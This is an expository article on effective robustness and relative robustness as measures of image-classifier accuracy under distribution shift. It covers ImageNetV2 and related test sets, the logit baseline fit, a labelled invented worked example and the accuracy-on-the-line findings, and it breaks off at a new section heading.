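# Effective and relative robustness as measures of model performance under distribution shift

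## Distribution shift and the test sets used to study it

Effective robustness and relative robustness are two measures of how well a machine-learning model keeps its accuracy on data unlike its training data. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) proposed both for image classifiers. Most of the evidence about the two measures still comes from test sets built around ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs.

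An image classifier is a program that takes an image and picks one label for it from a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "throne". Developers do not write its rules by hand. They fit it to a training set of labeled images and then count its correct answers on a test set, which holds other images. The usual score is top-1 accuracy: the share of test images for which the classifier's highest-ranked label matches the recorded one. The standard version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 images on which researchers compare models. (Officially those 50,000 are the validation set, but most papers treat them as the test set.)

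A test score is useful because it estimates how well a classifier will do on images that nobody has labeled yet. The estimate is sound only if those images are in-distribution (ID), meaning they come from the same source as the training data. In practice, they often come from a different source and are out-of-distribution (OOD). This kind of difference between the training data and the data at test time or in use is called a distribution shift. For example, *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) mentions health workers in Thailand who used classifiers for diabetic eye disease that had been tuned in a laboratory, and whose performance dropped in the field. To study a distribution shift, researchers test the same model on two test sets. Its score on the reference test set, usually ImageNet, is its standard accuracy, and its score on the shifted test set is its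 shifted accuracy.

### The ImageNetV2 replication

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to rebuild the ImageNet test set without any distribution shift, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They gathered candidate photographs from Flickr, which ImageNet's creators had also used, and kept to uploads from a similar period. They showed the candidates in grids of 48 to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to select every image of a given class. At least ten workers saw each image. An image's selection frequency is the share of those workers who selected it.

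Each grid also included some original ImageNet images, so the team could estimate how often workers selected them. For each class, the team then sampled ten new images whose selection frequencies matched those of the originals, producing the 10,000-image ImageNetV2.

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model in the study fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a network from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Recht and colleagues equate the loss with about five years of progress in the field.

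They split the rise in error into three parts. Write L for a model's error rate, S and S′ for the old and new test sets, and D and D′ for the populations of images behind them:

L(S′) − L(S) = [L(D) − L(S)] + [L(D′) − L(D)] + [L(S′) − L(D′)]

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap. Researchers had spent years choosing and tuning models by their scores on the same 50,000 images, which could have inflated those scores. The middle bracket is the distribution gap, a systematic difference between the old images and the new. The last bracket is random sampling error, which is about one point either way for 10,000 images.

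Model rankings hardly changed between the old and new test sets. The top model slipped to third, the fourth rose to first, and AlexNet came 64th on both. Later models also lost slightly less accuracy than earlier ones. A point gained on the old set went with about 1.1 points on the new one, along a nearly straight line. If the adaptivity gap had caused the drop, as conventional wisdom held, later models should have lost more and the ranking should have changed, because later models had been through more rounds of tuning on the old set. Recht and colleagues concluded that the distribution gap was the main cause, though they could not exclude a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount.

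Small choices in selecting images had a large effect on accuracy. When the team instead took the ten candidates per class with the highest selection frequency, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test set, whereas on the matched version it was 11.8 points lower. Both versions had correct labels and came from the same pool.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching. Ten workers give a noisy estimate of an image's true selection frequency. ImageNet's images had already passed a filter, while the Flickr candidates had not, so a high estimate for a candidate was more likely to be due to chance. With 40 workers per image, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After correcting for the bias, they estimate that only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point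 fall in accuracy remain unexplained. By this account, most of the fall occurs because ImageNetV2 is a somewhat harder test than its makers intended.

Another part of the fall in accuracy comes from top-1 scoring. A photograph labeled "desk" may also show a monitor, but a classifier that answers "monitor" gets no credit. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) report that about 48% of ImageNetV2 images have multiple valid labels, compared with 16% in the original test set. When they accepted any valid label, the accuracy gap between the two sets shrank from 6–14 points to 0–11 across 315 models. The difference in the share of multi-label images is probably smaller than they report, because the 16% comes from an older relabeling. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabeled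 the original test set from scratch and found multiple valid labels for 33.3% of its images.

The best evidence that bad or ambiguous labels don't explain the rest of the drop comes from human accuracy. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) had five trained labelers, all co-authors, classify 1,000 images from each set in shuffled order, and counted any valid label as correct. Harder labels would have lowered the human scores too, but each person's accuracy on the two sets differed by less than one point. The best labeler scored 97.3% on the original images and 96.5% on the new ones. Every model still lost 5 to 8 points, with ResNet-50, a widely used network, falling from 84.2% to 75.7%.

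Five people is a small group, but the result is consistent with the one about selection frequency. Selection frequency is how often crowd workers confirm an image's label when shown it in a grid of 48 images. Shankar and colleagues gave their trained labelers 100 reference images per class and a written guide, and the labelers spent a median of 26 seconds on each image. An image can be harder for a hurried crowd worker and a neural network without being harder for these trained labelers.

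### Natural and synthetic shifts

ImageNetV2 is an example of a natural shift, a term Taori and colleagues use for test sets that consist only of unmodified images. They call a shift synthetic if it comes from altering existing images specifically to test robustness, for instance with noise, blur or adversarial perturbations. Synthetic shifts are easy to make, and a formula describes them exactly. Natural shifts are closer to the data a model receives in use, but nobody can specify exactly what has changed.

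The table lists the test sets that researchers rely on. Several cover only some of ImageNet's classes. For these, researchers compute standard accuracy on ImageNet images from the same classes, so that both scores refer to the same task.

| Test set | What changes | Classes | Images | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, same collection procedure | 1,000 | 10,000 | Natural |
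| ObjectNet | Household objects in unusual positions and settings | 113 shared with ImageNet | 18,574 in those classes | Natural |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | Video frames and their near-identical neighbors | 30 broad classes | 1,109 sets of about 20 frames | Natural |
| YTBB-Robust | The same, from YouTube videos | 24 broad classes | 2,030 sets of about 20 frames | Natural |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong | 200 | 7,500 | Natural |
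| ImageNet-R | Paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions | 200 | 30,000 | Natural |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 1,000 | 50,000 | Natural |
| ImageNet-C | Noise, blur, weather and digital effects | 1,000 | The ImageNet test set in 75 versions | Synthetic |
| Stylized images | Texture replaced by that of an artwork | 1,000 | The ImageNet test set, repainted | Synthetic |
| Adversarial perturbations | Tiny pixel changes aimed at one model | 1,000 | Computed anew for each model | Synthetic |

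Paid workers photographed objects in their own homes for ObjectNet, following instructions about the background, the object's rotation and the camera angle. For example, a chair may lie on its side on a bed. The instructions were meant to break the usual pairings of object and setting that a classifier can exploit in ordinary photographs.

Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) introduced the two video sets in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*. They took one anchor frame from each video and up to ten frames on either side of it, and human reviewers removed any neighbor that looked noticeably different from the anchor. Researchers can treat the anchor frames as an ordinary new test set, or they can score the model on the worst frame in each group, so that it gets credit only if it labels every frame correctly.

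To build ImageNet-A, described in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) downloaded photographs from iNaturalist, Flickr and other sites and discarded every one that a pair of ResNet-50 classifiers could recognize. This filter reduced 81,413 dragonfly pictures to 8,925. A second filter, which limited how often the same confusion could recur, left 1,452, and the team chose 80 of those by hand. They estimate human accuracy on ImageNet-A at about 90%. Because the first filter depended on one particular model, ImageNet-A scores have an unusual relationship to standard accuracy, rising very slowly up to ResNet-50's level and steeply beyond it.

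*The Many Faces of Robustness*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, introduced ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Most of the images came from Flickr searches such as "lighthouse cartoon", and workers and then graduate students checked the labels. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) describes ImageNet-Sketch, a similar test set that covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes. It has 50 images per class, collected by searching Google Images for "sketch of" followed by the class name and cleaning the results by hand.

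Among the synthetic sets, ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet test images, each at five levels of severity, according to *RobustART* (2021). The types fall under noise, blur, weather and digital effects. Stylized images keep the outlines of the original photograph, but a neural network repaints the surfaces in the style of an artwork, which removes the texture cues that classifiers rely on.

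Adversarial perturbations differ in having no fixed set of images, because an algorithm searches for the small change to each image that most worsens the tested model's prediction. A bound ε limits the size of the change. Under the ℓ∞ bound, no pixel value may change by more than ε, which Taori and colleagues set to 0.5 and 2 steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale. Under the ℓ2 bound, the square root of the summed squared changes may not exceed ε.

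The division is less clear than it appears in the table. The paintings in ImageNet-R are unaltered, and its creators call them naturally occurring, but ImageNet's annotators were told to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings". A classifier trained on ImageNet is therefore tested on a kind of picture that was deliberately excluded from its training data. ImageNet-Sketch does not strictly meet the definition, because its creators added flipped and rotated copies to classes that had too few sketches. ObjectNet's photographs are unmodified but staged. ImageNet-A's are also unmodified, but they were chosen because a model failed on them, which resembles an adversarial attack. Blur is a synthetic effect in ImageNet-C but also occurs in many real photographs. It seems safest to read "natural" as "unaltered", not as "typical of what a model will encounter".

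Label quality is a separate concern. Taori and colleagues chose natural test sets that people had reviewed thoroughly, reasoning that an ideal classifier should then do about equally well on the original and shifted test sets. Later audits found label errors that weaken this assumption somewhat. Volkov and colleagues judge about 12% of the labels in the original ImageNet test set to be wrong. Their lower bounds for the share of mislabeled images in the newer sets are 5.8% for ImageNet-A, 5.6% for ImageNet-Sketch, 4.4% for ImageNetV2, 2.3% for ObjectNet and 1.5% for ImageNet-R.

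*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) estimates from one annotator's blind labels that 10% of ImageNet-A is mislabeled, about the same rate as for ImageNet. The errors are not spread evenly, however. Of the ImageNetV2 images that all 66 classifiers in one of Guo's comparisons got wrong, 67% had a wrong label. Much of what looks like the hardest part of ImageNetV2 is therefore unanswerable, which matters more as models improve.

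### Pretraining, CLIP and fine-tuning

Most classifiers of the 2010s were trained only on the ImageNet training set. Many later ones were first pretrained on a much larger and more general dataset. Developers may then fine-tune the model by continuing its training on the dataset of a particular task. For example, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues tested a network that was pretrained on about a billion Instagram images, with hashtags as labels, and then fine-tuned on ImageNet.

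CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million images and the text that accompanied them on the web. Training moved the numerical representation of each image closer to the representation of its own text and further from those of other texts. To classify an image, a user writes a short caption for each class, such as "a photo of a goldfish", and picks the class whose caption has the representation closest to the image's. This use is called zero-shot because the model performs the task without training on the task's own dataset. Developers can also fine-tune CLIP on ImageNet, as they can other pretrained models. The term "distribution shift" is less exact for a zero-shot model, since ImageNet was not its training set.

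## How effective robustness and relative robustness are defined and calculated

Taori and colleagues introduce their two measures with a pair of hypothetical models. Model A scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B is slightly more accurate on the shifted set, but A has a much smaller drop, 5 points compared with 14. Taori and colleagues would call A the more robust model because B's lead shrinks from 10 points on the standard set to one point on the shifted set.

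That verdict seems right, but the drop in accuracy is not a reliable guide in general. Ordinary models with higher standard accuracy often lose less. On ImageNetV2, for example, the best model in the replication study lost less than AlexNet did, although both lay close to the same trend line. Ranking models by their drops would therefore count part of every gain in accuracy as a gain in robustness. A model that guesses at random would show no drop at all, because it does equally badly on both test sets.

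Comparing shifted accuracies directly assumes that every model should have the same shifted accuracy, whatever its standard accuracy, while comparing drops assumes that shifted accuracy should rise one point for each point of standard accuracy. Effective robustness instead uses a relationship between the two accuracies estimated from real models. By that measure, A is more robust than B if ordinary models gain more than one point of shifted accuracy as their standard accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, and on ImageNetV2 they gain about 13 points.

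### Effective robustness

The calculation has six steps.

1. Choose a set of ordinary models. Taori and colleagues use 78, with designs ranging from AlexNet to EfficientNet, a family of networks from 2019. All of them learned only from the standard ImageNet training set, without any technique aimed at robustness. The models need to differ widely in accuracy, or they will not determine the trend well. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, widen the range by training some models on only a fraction of the data.
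2. Match the two test sets, keeping only the classes they share. When the shifted score is the worst-frame score on a video set, the standard score comes from the anchor frames of the same videos, not from ImageNet.
3. Convert both accuracies of each model to the logit scale, logit(x) = ln(x/(1−x)), where x is a fraction between 0 and 1. The ratio x/(1−x) is the odds of a correct answer. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, and 76% becomes about 1.15. The scale stretches both ends of the range, so that a rise from 90% to 95% covers almost twice the distance of a rise from 50% to 60%.
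4. Fit a straight line to the converted accuracies by linear regression. This gives a slope w and an intercept b.
5. Convert the line back to ordinary accuracies with expit(z) = 1/(1+e^(−z)), which reverses the logit. The result is the baseline function, which Shi and colleagues write out as β(x) = expit(w·logit(x) + b).
6. Subtract the baseline's prediction from the shifted accuracy that the model of interest actually achieves.

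If acc1(f) is the standard accuracy of a model f and acc2(f) is its shifted accuracy, its effective robustness is

ρ(f) = acc2(f) − β(acc1(f))

An ordinary model should have a ρ close to zero. A positive ρ means that the model does better under the shift than we would expect from an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy.

The parameters w and b are easier to interpret in terms of odds. The baseline predicts that a model's odds of a correct answer on the shifted test set equal its odds on the standard test set raised to the power w and multiplied by e^b. When w = 1, the baseline predicts no drop if b = 0, and if b is negative, it predicts that the shift cuts every model's odds by the same factor.

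The line is fitted on the logit scale, but ρ is in percentage points, so the same distance from the line can give different values of ρ. A model 0.1 logits above the line has a ρ of about 2.5 points if the baseline predicts 50% accuracy, but only about 0.9 points if it predicts 90%. It is therefore risky to compare ρ between models with very different accuracies, or between an easy test set and a hard one.

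Taori and colleagues chose the logit scale because it gave the best straight-line fits on their data, not because a theory required it. They fitted a single line for every test set except ImageNet-A, whose scores needed two pieces, one below and one above ResNet-50's standard accuracy. One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers asked what users should do if a future test set does not follow a straight line. Another reviewer replied that researchers can be expected to look at their results before applying the fit, and that a poor fit might even be a good way to spot an interesting new test set. The definition of ρ works with any baseline function, so the baseline need not be a straight line. But a value of ρ means little unless the reader can check that the baseline describes ordinary models well.

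### Relative robustness

Effective robustness has an obvious loophole. A technique could raise ρ while lowering both standard and shifted accuracy, and nobody would benefit from using it. Taori and colleagues therefore added a second measure. If a robustness intervention turns an original model f into an altered model f′, the relative robustness of the altered model is

τ(f′) = acc2(f′) − acc2(f)

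Relative robustness, τ, is the change in shifted accuracy that the intervention produces. Calculating it requires neither a baseline function nor standard accuracy. The name can be misleading because τ is a difference in percentage points, not a proportion.

### Uncertainty in the scores and the line

A model's accuracy on a test set is an estimate, because another sample of images would give a slightly different score. Taori and colleagues plot each model with a 99.5% Clopper–Pearson interval, which treats each image as an independent trial and gives the range of true accuracies reasonably compatible with the number of correct answers. For a model that scores 63%, the interval extends about 1.4 percentage points either way on the 10,000 images of ImageNetV2 and about 4 points on the 1,109 anchor frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust.

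The line is also uncertain, because it depends on which ordinary models are in the collection. Taori and colleagues estimate this uncertainty with a bootstrap. They take a random sample of the ordinary models, in which the same model can appear more than once, and fit a new line to it. After repeating this 1,000 times, they shade a 95% confidence region around the original line. The region does not account for errors from using a curve of the wrong shape or an unrepresentative collection of models.

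Small values of ρ are therefore weak evidence. The collection contains several ResNet-50 networks with ordinary training that differ only in the details of that training. Four of these have standard accuracies between 75.7% and 76.1%, but their values of ρ on ImageNetV2 range from −0.77 to +0.31. If an intervention moves ρ by half a point, retraining the same network might have moved it as much. However, all models are tested on the same images, and an image that is hard for one is often hard for another, so a comparison between two models is usually more precise than their separate intervals suggest.

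### A worked example

Suppose that the fit gives w = 0.9 and b = −0.5. (These numbers and the models below are invented.) The original model has a standard accuracy of 76%, whose logit is 1.1527. The line gives 0.9 × 1.1527 − 0.5 = 0.5374, and expit(0.5374) is 0.631. The baseline therefore predicts a shifted accuracy of 63.1%, which is also the original model's actual shifted accuracy.

The table compares it with a larger ordinary model and with four altered versions of the original.

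| Model | Standard accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Baseline prediction | ρ | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 63.1% | 63.1% | 0 | – |
| Larger ordinary model | 85% | 74.3% | 74.3% | 0 | +11.2 |
| Altered model P | 78% | 68.0% | 65.5% | +2.5 | +4.9 |
| Altered model Q | 70% | 60.0% | 56.5% | +3.5 | −3.1 |
| Altered model R | 82% | 67.0% | 70.4% | −3.4 | +3.9 |
| Altered model S | 74% | 58.0% | 60.9% | −2.9 | −5.1 |

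Developers of a robustness intervention hope for a model like P, which classifies more shifted images correctly than the original model does, and more than we would expect from its own standard accuracy.

Model Q has the highest ρ in the table, but it is less accurate than the original on both test sets, so it is not a good replacement. It might still interest researchers, because a technique that kept the extra 3.5 points without losing standard accuracy would be useful.

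Model R is the reverse case. It is more accurate than the original on both test sets, so it is the better choice of the two. But an ordinary model with 82% standard accuracy would be expected to reach 70.4% under the shift, and R reaches only 67%. The intervention raised the model's accuracy but lowered its effective robustness. Judged by τ or shifted accuracy alone, it would look like it had improved robustness.

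Model S is worse by both measures and has nothing to recommend it.

The larger ordinary model is the clearest example of why τ is not enough. Its τ of +11.2 is by far the highest in the table, but it lies exactly on the baseline, so its higher standard accuracy predicts all of its advantage under the shift.

A little algebra connects the two measures:

τ(f′) = [β(acc1(f′)) − β(acc1(f))] + [ρ(f′) − ρ(f)]

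The first bracket is the change in shifted accuracy predicted from the change in standard accuracy, and the second is the change in effective robustness. For model Q, the lower standard accuracy lowers shifted accuracy by 6.6 points and the added effective robustness raises it by 3.5, for a net change of −3.1. For the larger model, the first bracket accounts for all 11.2 points.

Taori and colleagues conclude that a useful robustness intervention should have both a positive ρ and a positive τ. However, the equation suggests that when the original model does not lie exactly on the baseline, the effect of the intervention is the change in ρ, not its final value. For example, an intervention that lowers a model's ρ from +2 to +1 has reduced its effective robustness, even though the altered model is still above the baseline.

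### Which models count as ordinary

The formulas do not specify the baseline models, so the researcher has to choose them. Taori and colleagues exclude any model that learned from extra data or was designed with robustness in mind, but a designer's purpose is not always clear. They classify AutoAugment and RandAugment, which apply automatically chosen distortions to training images, as ordinary training. They classify CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image into another, as a robustness intervention. One could easily argue for a different division, since all three methods vary the training images.

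For ImageNetV2, this choice probably matters little. Most of the EfficientNets trained with AutoAugment lie within about 0.3 points of the line, and a ResNet-50 trained with CutMix lies 1.1 points below it. Moving a few such models in or out of a group of 78 would hardly shift the fit. The choice could matter a good deal with a smaller group, or with a test set on which the methods differ more.

Which models count as "ordinary" also changes over time. If a technique that raises ρ becomes routine, later researchers may include models that use it in the baseline. That moves the line up, so the same models have a lower ρ than before. Values of ρ from two papers are comparable only if both papers use the same or very similar baselines. Shi and colleagues use a baseline that predicts shifted accuracy from two reference test sets at once.

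### Which model to measure relative robustness from

When the intervention is a change in training, the original model is usually obvious. A developer can train a ResNet-50 with and without the new technique and compare the two. A reviewer of the paper by Taori and colleagues asked what to compare against when the intervention is a new architecture, since no version of the same network exists without it. For one set of comparisons in the appendix, Taori and colleagues use only variants of ResNet-50 and measure each against the same plain ResNet-50. They give no general rule for other cases.

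The choice of comparison model can determine the value of τ. Suppose that the larger ordinary model in the worked example is a new architecture. Its τ is +11.2 relative to the original model at 76%, but zero relative to an older ordinary model that also has 85% standard accuracy. Whenever the comparison model lies on the baseline and has the same standard accuracy as the new model, τ equals ρ and adds no information. A sensible comparison is probably an older architecture that uses the same training data and a similar amount of compute, because that is what a developer would otherwise use. A value of τ is hard to interpret unless the paper names the comparison model and reports its accuracy.

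*MultiBench* (2021), a collection of tests for models that combine several kinds of input, such as images, text and sound, avoids the problem by using one comparison model throughout. This is a simple late-fusion model, which processes each kind of input separately and joins the results at the end. Using the same model makes scores comparable across architectures, but a sophisticated model can get a high relative robustness just by being better than a very basic one. *MultiBench* also changes the baseline for effective robustness from a line fitted to many models to the accuracy trend of the late-fusion model as the inputs become more corrupted. Other work, such as *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), keeps both original formulas and states that a robust model should improve on both measures.

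### Other measures with similar names

Several measures other than τ, some older and some newer, also use the word "relative". Hendrycks and Dietterich's *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), which introduced ImageNet-C, defines relative corruption error as the rise in a model's error rate from clean to corrupted images, divided by the corresponding rise for AlexNet. Lower values are better. This measure compares drops in accuracy, whereas τ compares accuracies under the shift. Its baseline is always AlexNet rather than the model before an intervention. It also does not account for how drops vary with standard accuracy among ordinary models.

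Later work on models that handle both images and text often uses "relative robustness" for a ratio. *Benchmarking Robustness of Adaptation Methods on Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Gu et al., 2023) compares ways of adapting a pretrained model to a new task. It defines relative robustness as 1 − ΔP/P, where P is performance on clean data and ΔP is the drop in performance under corruption. The result is the share of its clean performance that the model keeps.

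The ratio and τ can rank two methods in opposite orders. On one of Chen and colleagues' tasks, answering questions about images, full fine-tuning reached 66.75% accuracy on clean images and kept 84.86% of that on average under image corruptions. A single adapter, which trains only small added layers, reached 65.35% and kept 85.76%, the best ratio for that task. Multiplying these figures gives average accuracies under corruption of about 56.6% for full fine-tuning and 56.0% for the adapter. The adapter is therefore more robust by the ratio, but its τ relative to full fine-tuning is −0.6 points. This difference is small, and the ratios vary by about 5 points from one corruption to another, so neither method is clearly more robust.

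Standard accuracy also distorts the ratio. In the worked example, the original model keeps 83.0% of its accuracy, model Q keeps 85.7% and the larger ordinary model keeps 87.4%, so the ratio ranks the larger model as the most robust even though its ρ is zero. Very weak models can also get high ratios because they have little accuracy to lose. Chen and colleagues evidently saw this problem, since they cross out high ratios from methods with low performance. This safeguard is reasonable, but the choice of cutoff is a matter of judgment.

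Variants of the ratio remain common. *Robustness Analysis of Video-Language Models Against Visual and Language Perturbations* (2022) reports an absolute score based on the loss in points and a relative score that adjusts for clean performance. Both usually lie between 0 and 1, where 1 means no loss. *RemoteShield* (2026), which covers models for satellite and aerial images, reports a "relative performance drop", which is the loss divided by clean performance, or 100% minus the ratio that Chen and colleagues use.

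The term "effective robustness" does not always refer to ρ. Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, uses it for shifted accuracy divided by standard accuracy, and notes the conflict with the earlier definition. The study trained small image classifiers to copy a pretrained network's attention maps, which record the parts of an image that the network draws on. Ponnock compared fifteen such training runs that stopped at different times to see whether longer training made the models more robust. With the ratio, the correlation between stopping time and robustness was +0.98. With distances from a fitted baseline, the correlation was negative, between −0.56 and −0.85 depending on which models were used to fit the baseline.

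Both results describe the same models. Longer training raised both standard and shifted accuracy, and the ratio between them improved, but shifted accuracy rose more slowly than the baseline predicted from the gain in standard accuracy. Ponnock presents the second calculation as a check rather than a replacement, because only 24 models were available for the baseline and their standard accuracies ranged only from 82.5% to 89.3%. The correlation nonetheless had the same sign for all three baselines reported. It is worth checking which formula a recent paper uses for "effective robustness" before comparing its numbers with those from other papers.

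### Two reference points in a 2026 benchmark

Researchers still find that one reference point is too few. *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral et al., 2026) tests models that predict the movements of road users for self-driving cars. It divides existing driving data so that the test set contains situations that were rare or absent in training. Three separate divisions hold out scenes with many irrelevant road users, scenes with greater safety risks, and unusual road layouts.

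Each model gets two scores. Quality compares its errors with those of a naive model whose only input is the car's past path, with no map or information about other road users. Stability compares the model's errors with its own errors when the data are split at random, without a deliberate shift. Both scores divide the reference model's error by the model's error, so a value above 1 means that the model did better than its reference. For each error measure, Navarro and colleagues take the geometric mean of the ratios on familiar and held-out scenes, then average over five error measures and the three shifts. The table shows these averages.

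| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive model | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The rankings are nearly opposite. The naive model ranks last on quality and first on stability, which illustrates Navarro and colleagues' argument for using two scores, that a weak model's performance may drop little because it was already low. Holding out unusual road layouts also gave the naive model easier scenes, so part of its stability does not come from robustness. Its errors in final position are lower under this division than under random division, on both the familiar and the held-out scenes.

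Quality resembles τ with a fixed comparison model, and stability is a version of the raw drop. Neither score can replace ρ, because neither uses a baseline function to predict how much a model with a given standard performance should lose. Quality also combines performance on familiar scenes with performance under the shift, while τ uses only the latter. Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that the reference model is hard to choose. A model that assumes constant speed would be easy to understand, but it performs so poorly that comparisons with it reveal little. A naive trained model is a more demanding reference, but beating it is harder to interpret. The NeurIPS reviewer raised much the same difficulty about τ.

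### Whether recent papers control for standard accuracy

In 2020, Taori and colleagues complained that papers typically claimed better robustness on the basis of a higher score on a robustness test set. Some recent papers still do this. In *AspectCLIP*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a new way to train CLIP-like models and compare it with ordinary CLIP training and an earlier variant, CyCLIP, with all the models trained on the same captioned images. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNetV2 was 18.1% for CLIP, 21.1% for CyCLIP and 24.2% for AspectCLIP. Yao and colleagues conclude that their method significantly strengthens robustness to natural shifts, but they fit no baseline and calculate neither ρ nor any other measure that adjusts for standard accuracy.

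Their own figures show why the adjustment would help. CyCLIP beat CLIP by 2.9 points on ImageNetV2, but it also beat CLIP by 1.6 points on ImageNet, so higher standard accuracy would predict at least some of the ImageNetV2 gain. In top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's five highest-ranked, AspectCLIP beats CyCLIP by only 0.3 points on ImageNet but by 4.7 points on ImageNetV2. Higher standard accuracy seems unlikely to explain a gap of that size, so AspectCLIP may well have positive effective robustness. But its top-5 accuracy is also higher on ImageNetV2 (45.4%) than on ImageNet (41.7%), which is unusual and needs an explanation before anyone credits the training method.

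*CNS-Bench* (2025) tests models on generated images with gradually increasing changes, such as snow or a cartoon style. It reports accuracy drops for ResNets of different sizes and concludes that larger models are more robust. However, larger ResNets usually also have higher standard accuracy, which could explain their smaller drops. In the worked example, the larger ordinary model has a smaller drop than the original (10.7 points against 12.9), but its ρ is exactly zero. Determining whether larger ResNets are more robust than their standard accuracy predicts would require comparing their drops with those of other ordinary models at the same standard accuracy.

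## Why shifted accuracy tracks standard accuracy, and when it does not

Effective robustness means something only if ordinary models share a trend. Classical learning theory does not guarantee one. It offers bounds of the form

|acc1(f) − acc2(f)| ≤ d(D, D′)

where D and D′ are the distributions behind the standard and shifted test sets, and d is a distance between them. Models lost up to 14 points on ImageNetV2, so d must be at least about 0.14 there. For a model with 76% standard accuracy, the bound then allows any shifted accuracy from 62% to 90%. Yet the plain ResNet-50 networks near 76% all lie within a point of the baseline.

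### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested how far this regularity extends beyond ImageNet. They trained more than 3,000 models and ran about 100,000 evaluations. They trained many of the models on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and others to recognize land use in satellite images, animals in camera-trap photographs, or the orientation of rendered household objects. For each pair of test sets, they plotted every model's two accuracies and fitted a straight line.

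They rescaled both axes with the probit, which converts an accuracy into the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, and 95% becomes 1.645. The probit has nearly the same shape as the logit, and either one gives a much straighter trend than raw accuracies.

| Training data | Shifted test set | What changes | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
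| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | New images, closely matched collection | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | New images, closely matched collection | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | ImageNet pictures with the same ten labels | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Pictures from another benchmark | 0.995 | 456 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, fog | Artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, brightness | Altered brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
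| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | New images, closely matched collection | 0.996 | 219 |
| YCB-Objects | YCB-Objects, shifted | Lighting and texture of rendered objects | 0.975 | 39 |
| FMoW-WILDS | FMoW-WILDS, shifted | Later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam-WILDS | iWildCam-WILDS, shifted | Camera traps in new places | 0.536 | 63 |

R² is the share of the variation in rescaled shifted accuracy that the line accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit. The iWildCam figure is for models trained from scratch. Models pretrained on ImageNet follow a different line on iWildCam and fit it more closely, with an R² of 0.881.

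Miller and colleagues call this pattern "accuracy on the line". On several of these shifts, even logistic regression, random forests and nearest-neighbor methods, which label an image by its most similar training images, fall on the same line as modern neural networks. The line is well below the diagonal, where the two accuracies would be equal, so shifted accuracy is much lower than standard accuracy but still predictable from it. The classical bounds cannot describe this combination.

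A high R² does not by itself make small values of ρ trustworthy, because the models range from very weak to very strong, and even a loose trend can produce a high R² over such a range. A conjecture by Miller and colleagues is more useful for judging ρ. They propose that, for shifts such as CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 or ImageNet to ImageNetV2, every model trained in the usual way on the standard training set alone has a shifted accuracy within one point of the line. They regard their experiments as evidence for this, not proof. If they are right, a ρ of two or three points on one of these test sets needs an explanation.

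The fit is looser on some of the other ImageNet test sets. Taori and colleagues report r² values of 1.00 for ImageNetV2, 0.95 for ObjectNet, 0.95 for the anchor frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.83 for those of YTBB-Robust. They suspect that the YTBB-Robust fit is noisy because the dataset's broad classes do not match ImageNet's well.

Replacing a randomly chosen half of an ordinary model's answers with random guesses moves it off the line. Both accuracies fall by about half, so the model moves straight toward the origin on a plot of raw accuracies, while the baseline curves below that path. The original model in the worked example above, with 76% standard and 63.1% shifted accuracy, would fall to about 38% and 31.6%. The baseline predicts 28.1% shifted accuracy at 38% standard accuracy, so the half-random model has a ρ of +3.5, but its τ is −31.5. Miller and colleagues knew of no other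 intervention that moved models substantially off the line on these shifts without extra data. This one has no practical use, so they limited their conjecture to models trained in the usual way.

### Scale moves a model along the line

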